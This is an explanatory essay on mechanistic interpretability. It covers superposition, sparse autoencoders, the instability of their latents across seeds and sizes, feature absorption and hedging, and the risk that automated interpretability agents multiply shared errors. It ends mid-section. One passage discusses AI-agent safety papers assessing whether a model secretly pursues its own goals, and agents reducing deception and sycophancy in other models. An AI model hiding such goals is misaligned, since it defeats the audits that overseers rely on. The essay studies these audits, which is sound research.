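# Automating interpretability when its features and circuits may be the wrong units

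## Features, circuits and the automation of their study

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training and not by a programmer, so its source code does not explain how it works. Researchers have to take the trained network apart, and they must first decide what counts as a part. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes identifying the correct components as the first step of mechanistic interpretability. The kind of part a researcher chooses is the *unit of analysis*. A method's *ontology* is the full set of units and relations it takes to exist in a network.

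Much recent interpretability work is based on the view that networks represent *features*, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French", and that features combine into *circuits*, which produce particular behaviours. AI systems now do a good part of the work of finding and describing both.

### From neurons to directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the standard design, the transformer, as a shared channel called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks work on each position separately. They multiply the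 vector by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiply by a second matrix. The function is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each number between the two multiplications is a *neuron*.

Neurons are the obvious candidates for a unit of analysis because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Early work on image networks supported this choice. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Amodei recalls a "car detector" neuron that drew on wheel detectors firing below the car. Most neurons are harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues mention one in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model they studied, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*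 because they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

Most later work builds on the explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). On this account, a network usually represents a feature as a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any one neuron. The *superposition* hypothesis is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting these directions overlap.

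A small example from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, shows how it works. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store a colour. If red takes the direction (1, 0) and blue takes (0, 1), there is no room for green. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart make room for all of them:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

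The network stores a colour as the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount of red, green or blue it represents. Two different colours can therefore share a point. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), because its equal parts of green and blue cancel two-thirds of the red. This ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three are ever present together, which excludes salmon and white. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features must be absent on any one input.

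Overlap also causes interference. Pure red at full strength gives a reading of 1 along the red direction and −1/2 along each of the other two. A ReLU removes the negative readings, which is why a nonlinear step is important to the theory. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rare, networks of this kind stored extra ones along overlapping directions.

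In that experiment the researchers had made the features themselves and knew the right answer. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they have other possible causes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that if two feature directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions do not overlap.

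Bricken and colleagues describe a case with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

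### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and circuits

In a real network nobody knows the feature directions in advance, so researchers estimate them from activations. Their main instrument is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild the activations of a larger one from a few active entries of a big learned dictionary. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly shortened, an activation vector x passes through an encoder and a decoder:

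z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x ≈ W_dec z + b

The list z is much longer than x, typically 16 to 64 times as long, but nearly all of its entries are zero on any one input. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the activation space. One entry of z, together with its column, is a *latent*. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b and b_enc to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many activations:

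loss = ‖x − (W_dec z + b)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the sizes of the entries of z, weighted by the constant λ. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but small adjustments don't change the count, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Designers usually fix the length of each column at one. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking z and stretching the columns to compensate, without becoming sparser. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

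The usual measure of success is *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. It is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average vector, and 1 if it is perfect.

These dictionaries grew quickly. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Amodei reports more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts.

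Papers commonly call latents "features", which tacitly assumes that each latent matches something the network represents. The autoencoder learns whatever latents help it reconstruct activations sparsely, and these may or may not match features. Neither term of the loss measures what the network later does with x. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because they could use a latent's effect on the network's output as a separate test. They wanted a useful decomposition to meet three conditions: people can say when each latent is active, its effects on later computation fit that description, and the latents together account for a significant part of what the layer does.

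Researchers test a unit's effects by intervening on the model. They can switch the unit off and see what changes (*ablation*), or add a direction to the activations to change the output (*steering*). Anthropic's best-known demonstration of steering, "Golden Gate Claude", amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model, but not the computation that produced them. A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a small number of active latents. Replacing every MLP block with a transcoder produces a *replacement model*, in which it is easier to trace how one latent influences another.

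A *circuit* is a set of connected units that researchers propose carries out a particular behaviour. The units may be attention heads and whole MLP blocks, or latents. In Amodei's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and the "Texas" and "capital" features together activate "Austin".

### The work that AI systems have taken over

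Nobody can read through 30 million latents, and labelling them was an early job for language models. In the classic procedure, which Barez and colleagues describe, one model, the explainer, reads passages on which a latent is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "responds to Python code for reading and writing files". Another model, the simulator, receives the description and some new text and predicts how active the latent will be. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, and if the score is low, the latent gets a new description. Both the describing and the scoring are part of *automated interpretation*.

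Researchers went on to automate the study of circuits. Programs that search a network for the components behind a behaviour have existed for some years, but a person still has to interpret the diagrams they produce. Newer systems use language models to group a circuit's components and explain what they do. Amodei wrote that Anthropic, searching by hand, had found only a small number of circuits, that it expected a single model to contain millions, and that it was working on automating the search.

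A *research agent* is a language model with more freedom. It chooses and runs its own experiments over many steps, and it can call SAEs, circuit tracers and editing methods as tools. One use is auditing, the search for hidden faults in a model. Barez and colleagues sketch an audit of a model whose neutral wording hides a gender bias. The agent trains a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations to find out whether they carry information about gender. It then turns the probe into a steering direction and tests whether the model uses that direction, working out for itself which layers and token positions matter.

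Each stage builds on the one before. A language model uses feature labels to explain a circuit, and an agent uses the explanation to help decide what to try next. If the agent's tools are feature dictionaries, its units are fixed before it starts. Some agents need no units because they work only from a model's answers to prompts, but they explain nothing about the mechanism that produces those answers.

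### Three ways for the account to be wrong

The colour example shows what may go wrong. An SAE trained on many points in the two-dimensional colour space might learn three latents, one along each of the red, green and blue directions.

The simplest failure is a *wrong label*. The network uses the red direction, but the explainer model labels the latent "ripe fruit" after reading passages about tomatoes and cherries. The latent also activates on a fire engine, which shows that the label is wrong. The scoring step is meant to catch such errors, and fixing them requires a better description but no change to the unit.

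A different failure is an *arbitrary division*, where the units are one of many equally good sets. Cyan, magenta and yellow point in the opposite directions to red, green and blue. They too lie 120 degrees apart, and every point in the plane is a mixture of at most two of them. If the colours in the data are spread evenly around the circle, a cyan-magenta-yellow dictionary reconstructs the points just as accurately as a red-green-blue one, with just as small a penalty. Both dictionaries can be labelled accurately, and both work for steering, since a push along any of the six directions shifts the output towards that colour. But the two sets of latents produce circuits with different nodes and connections. This does no harm if the researcher presents the dictionary as a convenient description, but it is a mistake to present it as the network's own.

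Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. Suppose a true dictionary D* produced the activations, so that x = D*z* plus noise. A method identifies the features if it recovers D* and z*, apart from their order and scale. Barez and colleagues note that classical theory guarantees recovery when the true directions are close to right angles. When the directions overlap heavily, several different sparse combinations can give the same vector, and they consider heavy overlap probably unavoidable in large language models. In practice, dictionaries trained from different random starting points can differ substantially, and Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with partly random components score almost as well as fully trained ones.

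The deepest failure is a *wrong ontology*, where the network does not compute with such units at all. Suppose the later layers of the colour network use hue as an angle around a circle and saturation as the distance from its centre. Then no list of colour directions matches the computation. A dictionary would divide the circle into arcs with sensible names, and a bigger dictionary would explain more variance with finer arcs that also had sensible names. Shi and colleagues discuss a real case in which a language model represents a running count of characters along a curve, which a dictionary can only approximate with several separate directions.

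Besides curves, the right units might be pieces of the weights, or neurons after all. Barez and colleagues cite recent findings that the wide middle layer of an MLP block can be fairly interpretable without any dictionary. Bricken and colleagues asked early on whether features were "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, but similar features had appeared in different models, which suggested to them that features have some existence beyond any single model. A replacement model may also contain features and circuits that the original lacks, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal methods.

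Some cases do not fit neatly under one heading. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that fails to fire on "short" because a latent specific to that word has absorbed part of the first latent's direction. Changing the label to "starts with S, except for *short*" would make it accurate, but a unit that needs such a label is probably poorly chosen.

To judge which of these errors a result excludes, it helps to know how strong a claim the result supports. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels:

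1. The activations carry some information about the feature.
2. A stated kind of decoder can read its value accurately.
3. The method has recovered the feature's own direction.
4. The network behaves as before when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.
5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. The account predicts the results of interventions to which nobody fitted it.

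Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. A high label score shows that a description predicts when a latent is active, which is evidence against a wrong label but little evidence against the other two errors. Evidence at the third level would rule out an arbitrary division, but it depends on the assumption that there are true directions to recover. A wrong ontology can pass the fourth level, because a substitute may preserve behaviour without reproducing the computation, and the sixth level is the strictest test of the ontology.

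Even careful human researchers can produce incomplete explanations. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on group operations, a family of abstract multiplication rules. An analysis published in 2023 used representation theory to explain the algorithm the networks learned. In 2024, another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that incorporated both.

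## The argument that automation multiplies a shared error, and the argument against it

Human teams took about two years to correct the explanation of the group-operation networks twice. AI systems that study networks in bulk might make such corrections sooner, or they might turn out thousands of results that build on the incomplete explanation. The argument that they would multiply the error runs as follows:

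1. Some of the units are wrong. Part of what a dictionary contains comes from the way researchers trained it and not from the network.
2. Every automated stage, from labelling to the research agents' experiments, takes the units as given.
3. The usual checks cannot tell right units from wrong ones, because both pass at nearly the same rate.
4. More labour therefore yields more wrong findings, and these seem to corroborate one another because they share the same units.

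### Doubts about the units

Lewis Smith was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind when he published *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which argues against relying on them too heavily. Smith accepts that networks represent many properties of the input as directions, and thinks the evidence for this is good. The *strong feature hypothesis* is the much stronger claim that a network's whole computation works on such directions, and that each direction has one meaning, which people can understand in isolation. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely.

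Smith gives reasons to doubt this. A computer program that repeats a step needs a variable to count the repetitions. A network might keep a similar counter along some direction, but the counter would not correspond to anything in the text the network reads, and only someone who understood the whole procedure could say what it was for. Other knowledge may not be represented by any direction. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, and the reason for the preference may not be stored in any part of the program. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls such knowledge tacit. On this view, circuits may come first and sometimes produce features as a by-product.

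On this argument, researchers can still use a catalogue of features to show that a model represents something worrying, but if the model can compute things it does not explicitly represent, they cannot use the catalogue to show that nothing worrying is there. In a reply to a comment, Smith adds that the strong hypothesis is at least open to counterexamples, whereas researchers often left the word "feature" so vague that nobody could disprove the claim.

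Chughtai and Bushnaq explain in *activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) how a dictionary can go wrong even when the network does use directions. Suppose a network sees blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. The network's own features are blue, red, square and circle, with two present at a time. A sparse autoencoder with four latents will instead learn one latent for each combination, because the sparsity penalty is lower when only one latent is active at a time.

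The label "blue square" would predict its latent's activity perfectly, but if the output depended on colour alone, a circuit drawn with these latents would show "blue square" and "blue circle" as separate causes. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect the same problem where a network needs several neurons to calculate one quantity. Later layers may use only one combination of those neurons, and a dictionary trained on the activations has no information about which one. Its latents could still look interpretable, since each would tend to be active during a particular subtask.

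Others think the problems extend to the field's foundations. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) points out that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, that small dictionaries miss features, and that the latents of large ones are not basic. Sharkey calls these anomalies a crisis in the sense of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used the word for periods when unsolved problems lead researchers to question their basic assumptions. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a network's reasoning consists of processes people could understand. They would start by studying patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without tracing molecules.

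Researchers still use these doubtful units. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *The Story So Far* (2026) how confidence in feature maps collapsed in 2024 and 2025, but notes that Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder in its published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026), Barez proposes a system in which a doctor questions a model's diagnosis and an agent finds the responsible features or circuits and permanently edits the model. Barez concedes that the limits of neurons and latents may require "rethinking the basis of computation in latent space". He proposes to judge success by whether experts can spot errors and whether the edits fix them. Those are sensible goals for a medical tool but weak tests of the units, since steering worked with either dictionary in the colour example.

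### A check that passes almost everything

The claim that wrong units pass the usual checks has some experimental support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper gathers reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) indicates that label scores have the same weakness.

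An example with invented numbers shows what this does to a large project. Suppose half of all units are real. A real unit passes a certain check 90% of the time, and a wrong one passes it 87% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a unit is real, given that it has passed, is

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.87) = 0.508

So one pass raises confidence from 50% to 50.8%. Each further pass multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.87, or about 1.03, if the checks are independent. This means that wrong units that have passed nine checks are no more likely than other wrong units to pass a tenth. Ten independent passes raise confidence to about 58%, and it takes 65 to reach 90%. If the checks miss the same errors, the later passes add almost nothing. A single pass on a check that wrong units pass only 10% of the time raises confidence from 50% to 90%.

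Suppose AI systems label a million units and apply the weak check once to each label. Of the labels, 885,000 pass, and 435,000 of those are wrong. Labelling ten times as many units would produce ten times as many wrong labels, and the proportion of wrong labels would stay the same. With the stricter check, only 500,000 of the million labels would pass, and 50,000 of those would be wrong.

More labour does reduce errors that are independent of one another. If each of n measurements has an error with variance σ², and a share ρ of that variance comes from a cause common to them all, the variance of their average is

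ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

As n grows, the right-hand term shrinks but the left-hand term stays the same. If a typical error is 10 points and none of it is shared, the average of a hundred measurements is off by about 1 point. If half of the variance is shared, the average is off by about 7 points, and taking a million measurements would barely reduce that.

A shared cause of error makes any single circuit more likely to be wholly real, but it makes errors across many circuits harder to notice. Suppose a circuit has five units that have each passed the weak check once, so each has a 50.8% chance of being real. If their errors are independent, all five are real only about 3% of the time (0.508 to the fifth power). If one cause makes them all right or all wrong, all five are real about half the time. Among a thousand circuits with independent errors, about 34 would be sound and the rest would be wrong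 in different ways, so researchers who compared them would probably find contradictions. If one cause makes all thousand right or all wrong, there is about an even chance that every circuit is wrong and that they are all consistent with one another.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, raise this problem for AI safety research in general. They imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. The papers are reassuring if treated as independent, but if all ten assume the same theory of how such models behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason. They expect AI research to be more correlated than human research because the agents share weights and training data. They also expect the volume of AI research to hide the connections between papers.

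Agents might also be slow to question a framework that dominates their training data. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes a system of AI agents for scientific research, warns of "perpetual normal science" but adds that better design could reduce the risk. Normal science is Kuhn's term for work that extends an accepted framework. A study by James Evans and co-authors, discussed in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, offers a little evidence that research is already narrowing. It found that AI-aided research concentrates on a smaller set of topical questions, but it looked at scientists who use AI, not at agents that choose their own experiments.

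### What cheap experiments could change

Human researchers make the same error, only more slowly. According to Sharkey, researchers had identified polysemantic neurons in deep artificial networks by 2016, and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah was stressing the problem in 2018. The first widely adopted remedy, sparse dictionaries, did not arrive until 2022 and 2023. Neuroscientists had been describing similar neurons in brains since perhaps 1998.

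The field's next change of opinion was also disorderly. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a comic song about the field with long annotations, Christopher Potts of Stanford recalls that between about May 2024 and March 2025 people spoke of interpretability as if it consisted of sparse autoencoders, although there was little evidence that these worked better than the alternatives. By his account, most negative evaluations had little effect until influential insiders turned critical, and then opinion changed abruptly. Potts helped to develop a rival method, so he is hardly neutral, but the episode he describes happened without automated research agents.

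Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that sciences get stuck because researchers improve a framework in small steps until no small step helps, even if a very different framework would do better. Switching is hard because doctoral students spend years mastering the old methods, reviewers trained in those methods distrust new ones, and funders want preliminary results. Mabrok thinks AI could deepen this lock-in or help scientists explore alternatives. The second possibility is easy to picture in interpretability, where an agent could train a dictionary and a rival decomposition of the same network, run the same tests on both, and drop the one that does worse without losing years of training or a reputation.

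*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) calls the field "a dream problem for research agents", because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many of the claims by intervening on the model. Agents also make replication easier, and at least one has already corrected a published finding. Tan thinks the bottleneck moved in 2025 from running experiments to reviewing the agents' work and deciding whether to trust it. Tan's reviewing system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether a rerun gives the same result, and whether the finding extends to new cases. Only the last check does much to test whether the units are right, since an experiment that uses the wrong units can still be repeatable.

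Bowkis and colleagues say that later work exposes earlier mistakes in most fields, but that alignment is an exception because a mistaken safety assessment could let a dangerous model into use before anyone notices. An error in a circuit diagram of a small, harmless model is not urgent in this way, and agents can keep testing the diagram for as long as the computing budget lasts. The error becomes urgent when a company relies on the diagram to decide whether a new model is safe.

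Agents have done well where failure is easy to see. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in other models. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour, checked its benchmark scores and tried again. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The humans had up to eight hours each but only one attempt, so part of the agents' advantage was the chance to learn from failed experiments. Interpretability, by contrast, has no accepted benchmark that reliably detects a wrong unit.

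### Whether the checks can fail

Both sides can agree that some units are wrong and that automation multiplies whatever passes the checks. They disagree about whether wrong units can fail those checks. If wrong units pass 87% of the time, the mistake stays hidden even after a million labels, but if they pass 10% of the time, it shows up in the first thousand, because about half of those labels fail.

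Researchers can try to measure that pass rate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating each analysis on control networks, such as one with the same design but random weights, and notes that these are easy to build. If 87% of the latents from a random network pass a check, passing it means little. Potts reports that when a method finds structure in a random network, that structure fails to generalise meaningfully to new cases. So spurious units can fail some checks, and agents could run those checks on every finding.

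Comparison with a random network does not detect every kind of wrong unit, though. A trained network may separate colours and shapes far more cleanly than a random one, so the "blue square" latent could outperform the control and still be the wrong division. Detecting the error takes an experiment for which the two divisions imply different results. A researcher could find the change in activations that turns a blue square into a red one, then apply it to a blue circle. If the network processes colour separately from shape, the model should now treat the circle as red. If it uses four unrelated latents, one for each combination, there is no reason to expect that result. The experiment is easy to run, but somebody first has to think of colour and shape as candidate units.

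Ablation alone may not suggest the right candidates. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* refers to a thought experiment in which scientists study a microprocessor as they might study a brain, by disabling parts of it. The method fails to reveal how the chip is organised, even though engineers understand it at every level.

A failed check helps only if someone treats the failure as evidence against the unit. When a label scores badly, the explainer model rewrites the label and leaves the latent unchanged. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* illustrates the danger with entropy, which rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separated gases mix. An observer who has never heard of entropy concludes that the quantity must be polysemantic. An agent that can only rewrite descriptions would keep adding causes to the label, and each addition would improve the label's score.

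## Dictionaries that change with the random seed and barely beat random ones

If a dictionary's latents are the network's own units, they should reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary on the same network with a different random seed or dictionary size. Researchers can also fill part of the dictionary with random numbers, or randomise the network itself, and see whether the usual scores fall. Most of the results count against treating latents as the network's own units, though some of the best-known results are weaker than one would expect from their headline numbers.

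### Changing the seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights generated from a number called the seed. Two runs with different seeds store their latents in different orders, so researchers have to pair up the latents before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

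Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This is fairly lenient, since it allows angles of up to about 45 degrees.

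Two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents were trained on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both runs used the same text in the same order but different random seeds, and the dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Adding more seeds increased the overlap slowly. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia block, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

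A high label score doesn't mean that a latent will appear in both runs. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other run pointed in an almost unrelated direction and responded to characters inside longer words. Shared latents had better label scores on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. Each dictionary contains accurately labelled latents that the other lacks, so the problem is that the division into latents is arbitrary, even when the labels are right. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features a model really uses.

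The percentage depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more latents active at once, and more overlap after longer training. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with three seeds on the even smaller Pythia 70M. The share of latents with a match in both other runs was 64% with 64 latents active at a time, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. The last setting is extreme because the activations have only 512 dimensions, so 256 active latents are hardly sparse. Nearly four-fifths of the latents in that setting were rarely or never active.

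The latents a dictionary learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, and compared them with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million, but under Paulo and Belrose's matching rule, only 17% of the latents in one common design matched the reference at that point, up from 2% at 5 million and rising to 29% at 50 million. Label scores did not rise steadily with more data, and in several settings they fell. Anyone who stops training when the scores level off will therefore stop while the latents are still changing.

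### What the unstable latents have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, with 64 latents active at a time. About 52% of latents were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were *unstable*, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

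The team then switched off random sets of latents and measured the damage. Unstable latents are active on about 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents still barely affected reconstruction and only slightly worsened the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more harm. The labels also differed, with the word "substring" occurring in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

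The unstable latents are also less random than they seem. As a group, they occupy a lower-dimensional region of activation space than the stable latents, and the main directions of that region are nearly the same across seeds. Similarly, in the colour example, a red-green-blue dictionary and a cyan-magenta-yellow one share no directions but cover the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could cause instability by building artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Runs with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, and they matched the true features poorly.

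This partly answers the worry about seeds. If dictionaries disagree only about how to divide a small region, researchers can treat the whole region as the unit, and the latents inside it have little effect anyway. But a latent that is active on only one token in 500 could control a rare behaviour that a safety auditor would want to find, even though it has little effect on average prediction error. The shared region might also contain a curve rather than a set of separate directions, in which case latents would be the wrong kind of unit, however they were chosen. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their artificial example shows one way instability can arise, but does not prove that every unstable latent arises that way.

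Training 96 dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues trained a classifier that uses six statistics from a single run to predict which latents would reappear in others. Given one stable latent and one unstable one, it ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The most predictive statistic was how close a latent's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents with closer neighbours reappeared more often, although the team had expected isolated ones to be more reliable. An automated labelling system could use such a classifier to flag doubtful latents before anyone relies on them.

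### Changing the size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier hope that a large enough dictionary would contain all of a network's features. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be broken down into others).

They tested completeness by *stitching*, or moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the small dictionary lacked, and they call it a *novel* latent. If adding it increases the error, the small dictionary already had that information and the combined one now counts it twice. This is a *reconstruction* latent, and it should replace the similar latents in the small dictionary.

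The team compared dictionaries for GPT-2 that ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. The one with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 has no similar latent. On text where that latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The team could convert each dictionary into the next size up, from 768 to 12,288 latents, by adding novel latents and swapping reconstruction latents step by step. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

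In the larger dictionaries, by contrast, some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as if they were combinations of them. This is the "blue square" problem again, in which the sparsity penalty favors one latent for a combination of two features over a separate latent for each.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a *meta-SAE*, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and rebuilt each latent in a dictionary of 49,152 from about four entries on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of the entries that made up a latent, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The entries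 also resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2.

The breakdown is far from exact, since the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. It is also based only on those directions, not on how the network uses them. The Einstein direction may lie close to the one for scientists because the ideas are related, even if later layers treat Einstein as a single item. The experiments do show that small dictionaries leave things out and that large ones contain latents that other dictionaries divide further. As a dictionary grows, it gains some of what was missing but also more of these divisible latents, so there is no obvious size at which to stop. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing a size to suit the task.

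### Absorption and hedging

Even when a network does have clear features, the loss function can favour the wrong latents. Suppose one axis of a two-dimensional space stands for "starts with S" and the other for "is the word *short*". The word "snake" lies at (1, 0). The word "short" has both properties and lies at (1, 1). Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct both words perfectly:

- Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). It builds "short" from both latents, each with activity 1, so the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2.
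- Dictionary B has the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). It builds "short" from the second latent alone, with activity 1.41, so the penalty is proportional to 1.41.

Training therefore favors B. But in B the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short", because the other latent already supplies the S. This is called *feature absorption*, and it arises when one feature occurs only alongside a more general one.

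In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. The "short" example comes from one of Google DeepMind's public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. Switching off the latent for "short" sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. This no longer had a significant effect when the team first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, so the latent for the word was carrying the information about its first letter.

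So a latent failing to fire is poor evidence that the feature is absent. Chanin and colleagues point out that this matters a lot for latents meant to detect bias or deception. Changing the seed doesn't fix the problem, because the loss favours absorption from any starting point.

A dictionary that is too small has another problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe. Take the same two features, but allow only one latent, whose activity is the component of the activation along its direction. Let 30% of tokens be other words starting with S, 10% be "short", and the rest have neither property. (The proportions are from one of the paper's own calculations.) If the latent points exactly along "starts with S", it reconstructs the other S words perfectly but misses part of "short", with a squared error of 1. The average error is

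0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.100

If the latent tilts 17 degrees towards "short", it does slightly worse on the other S words and much better on "short":

0.3 × 0.084 + 0.1 × 0.445 = 0.070

The tilted latent has the lower error, so training mixes the two features. This effect, called *feature hedging*, requires only that the features be correlated. If the correlation is negative, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing feature.

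Enlarging a dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, and shrinking it does the opposite. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents and found it at every size. Both faults are forms of arbitrary division, with the added difficulty that the worse division has a lower loss than the better one.

### A test with known answers

No one knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

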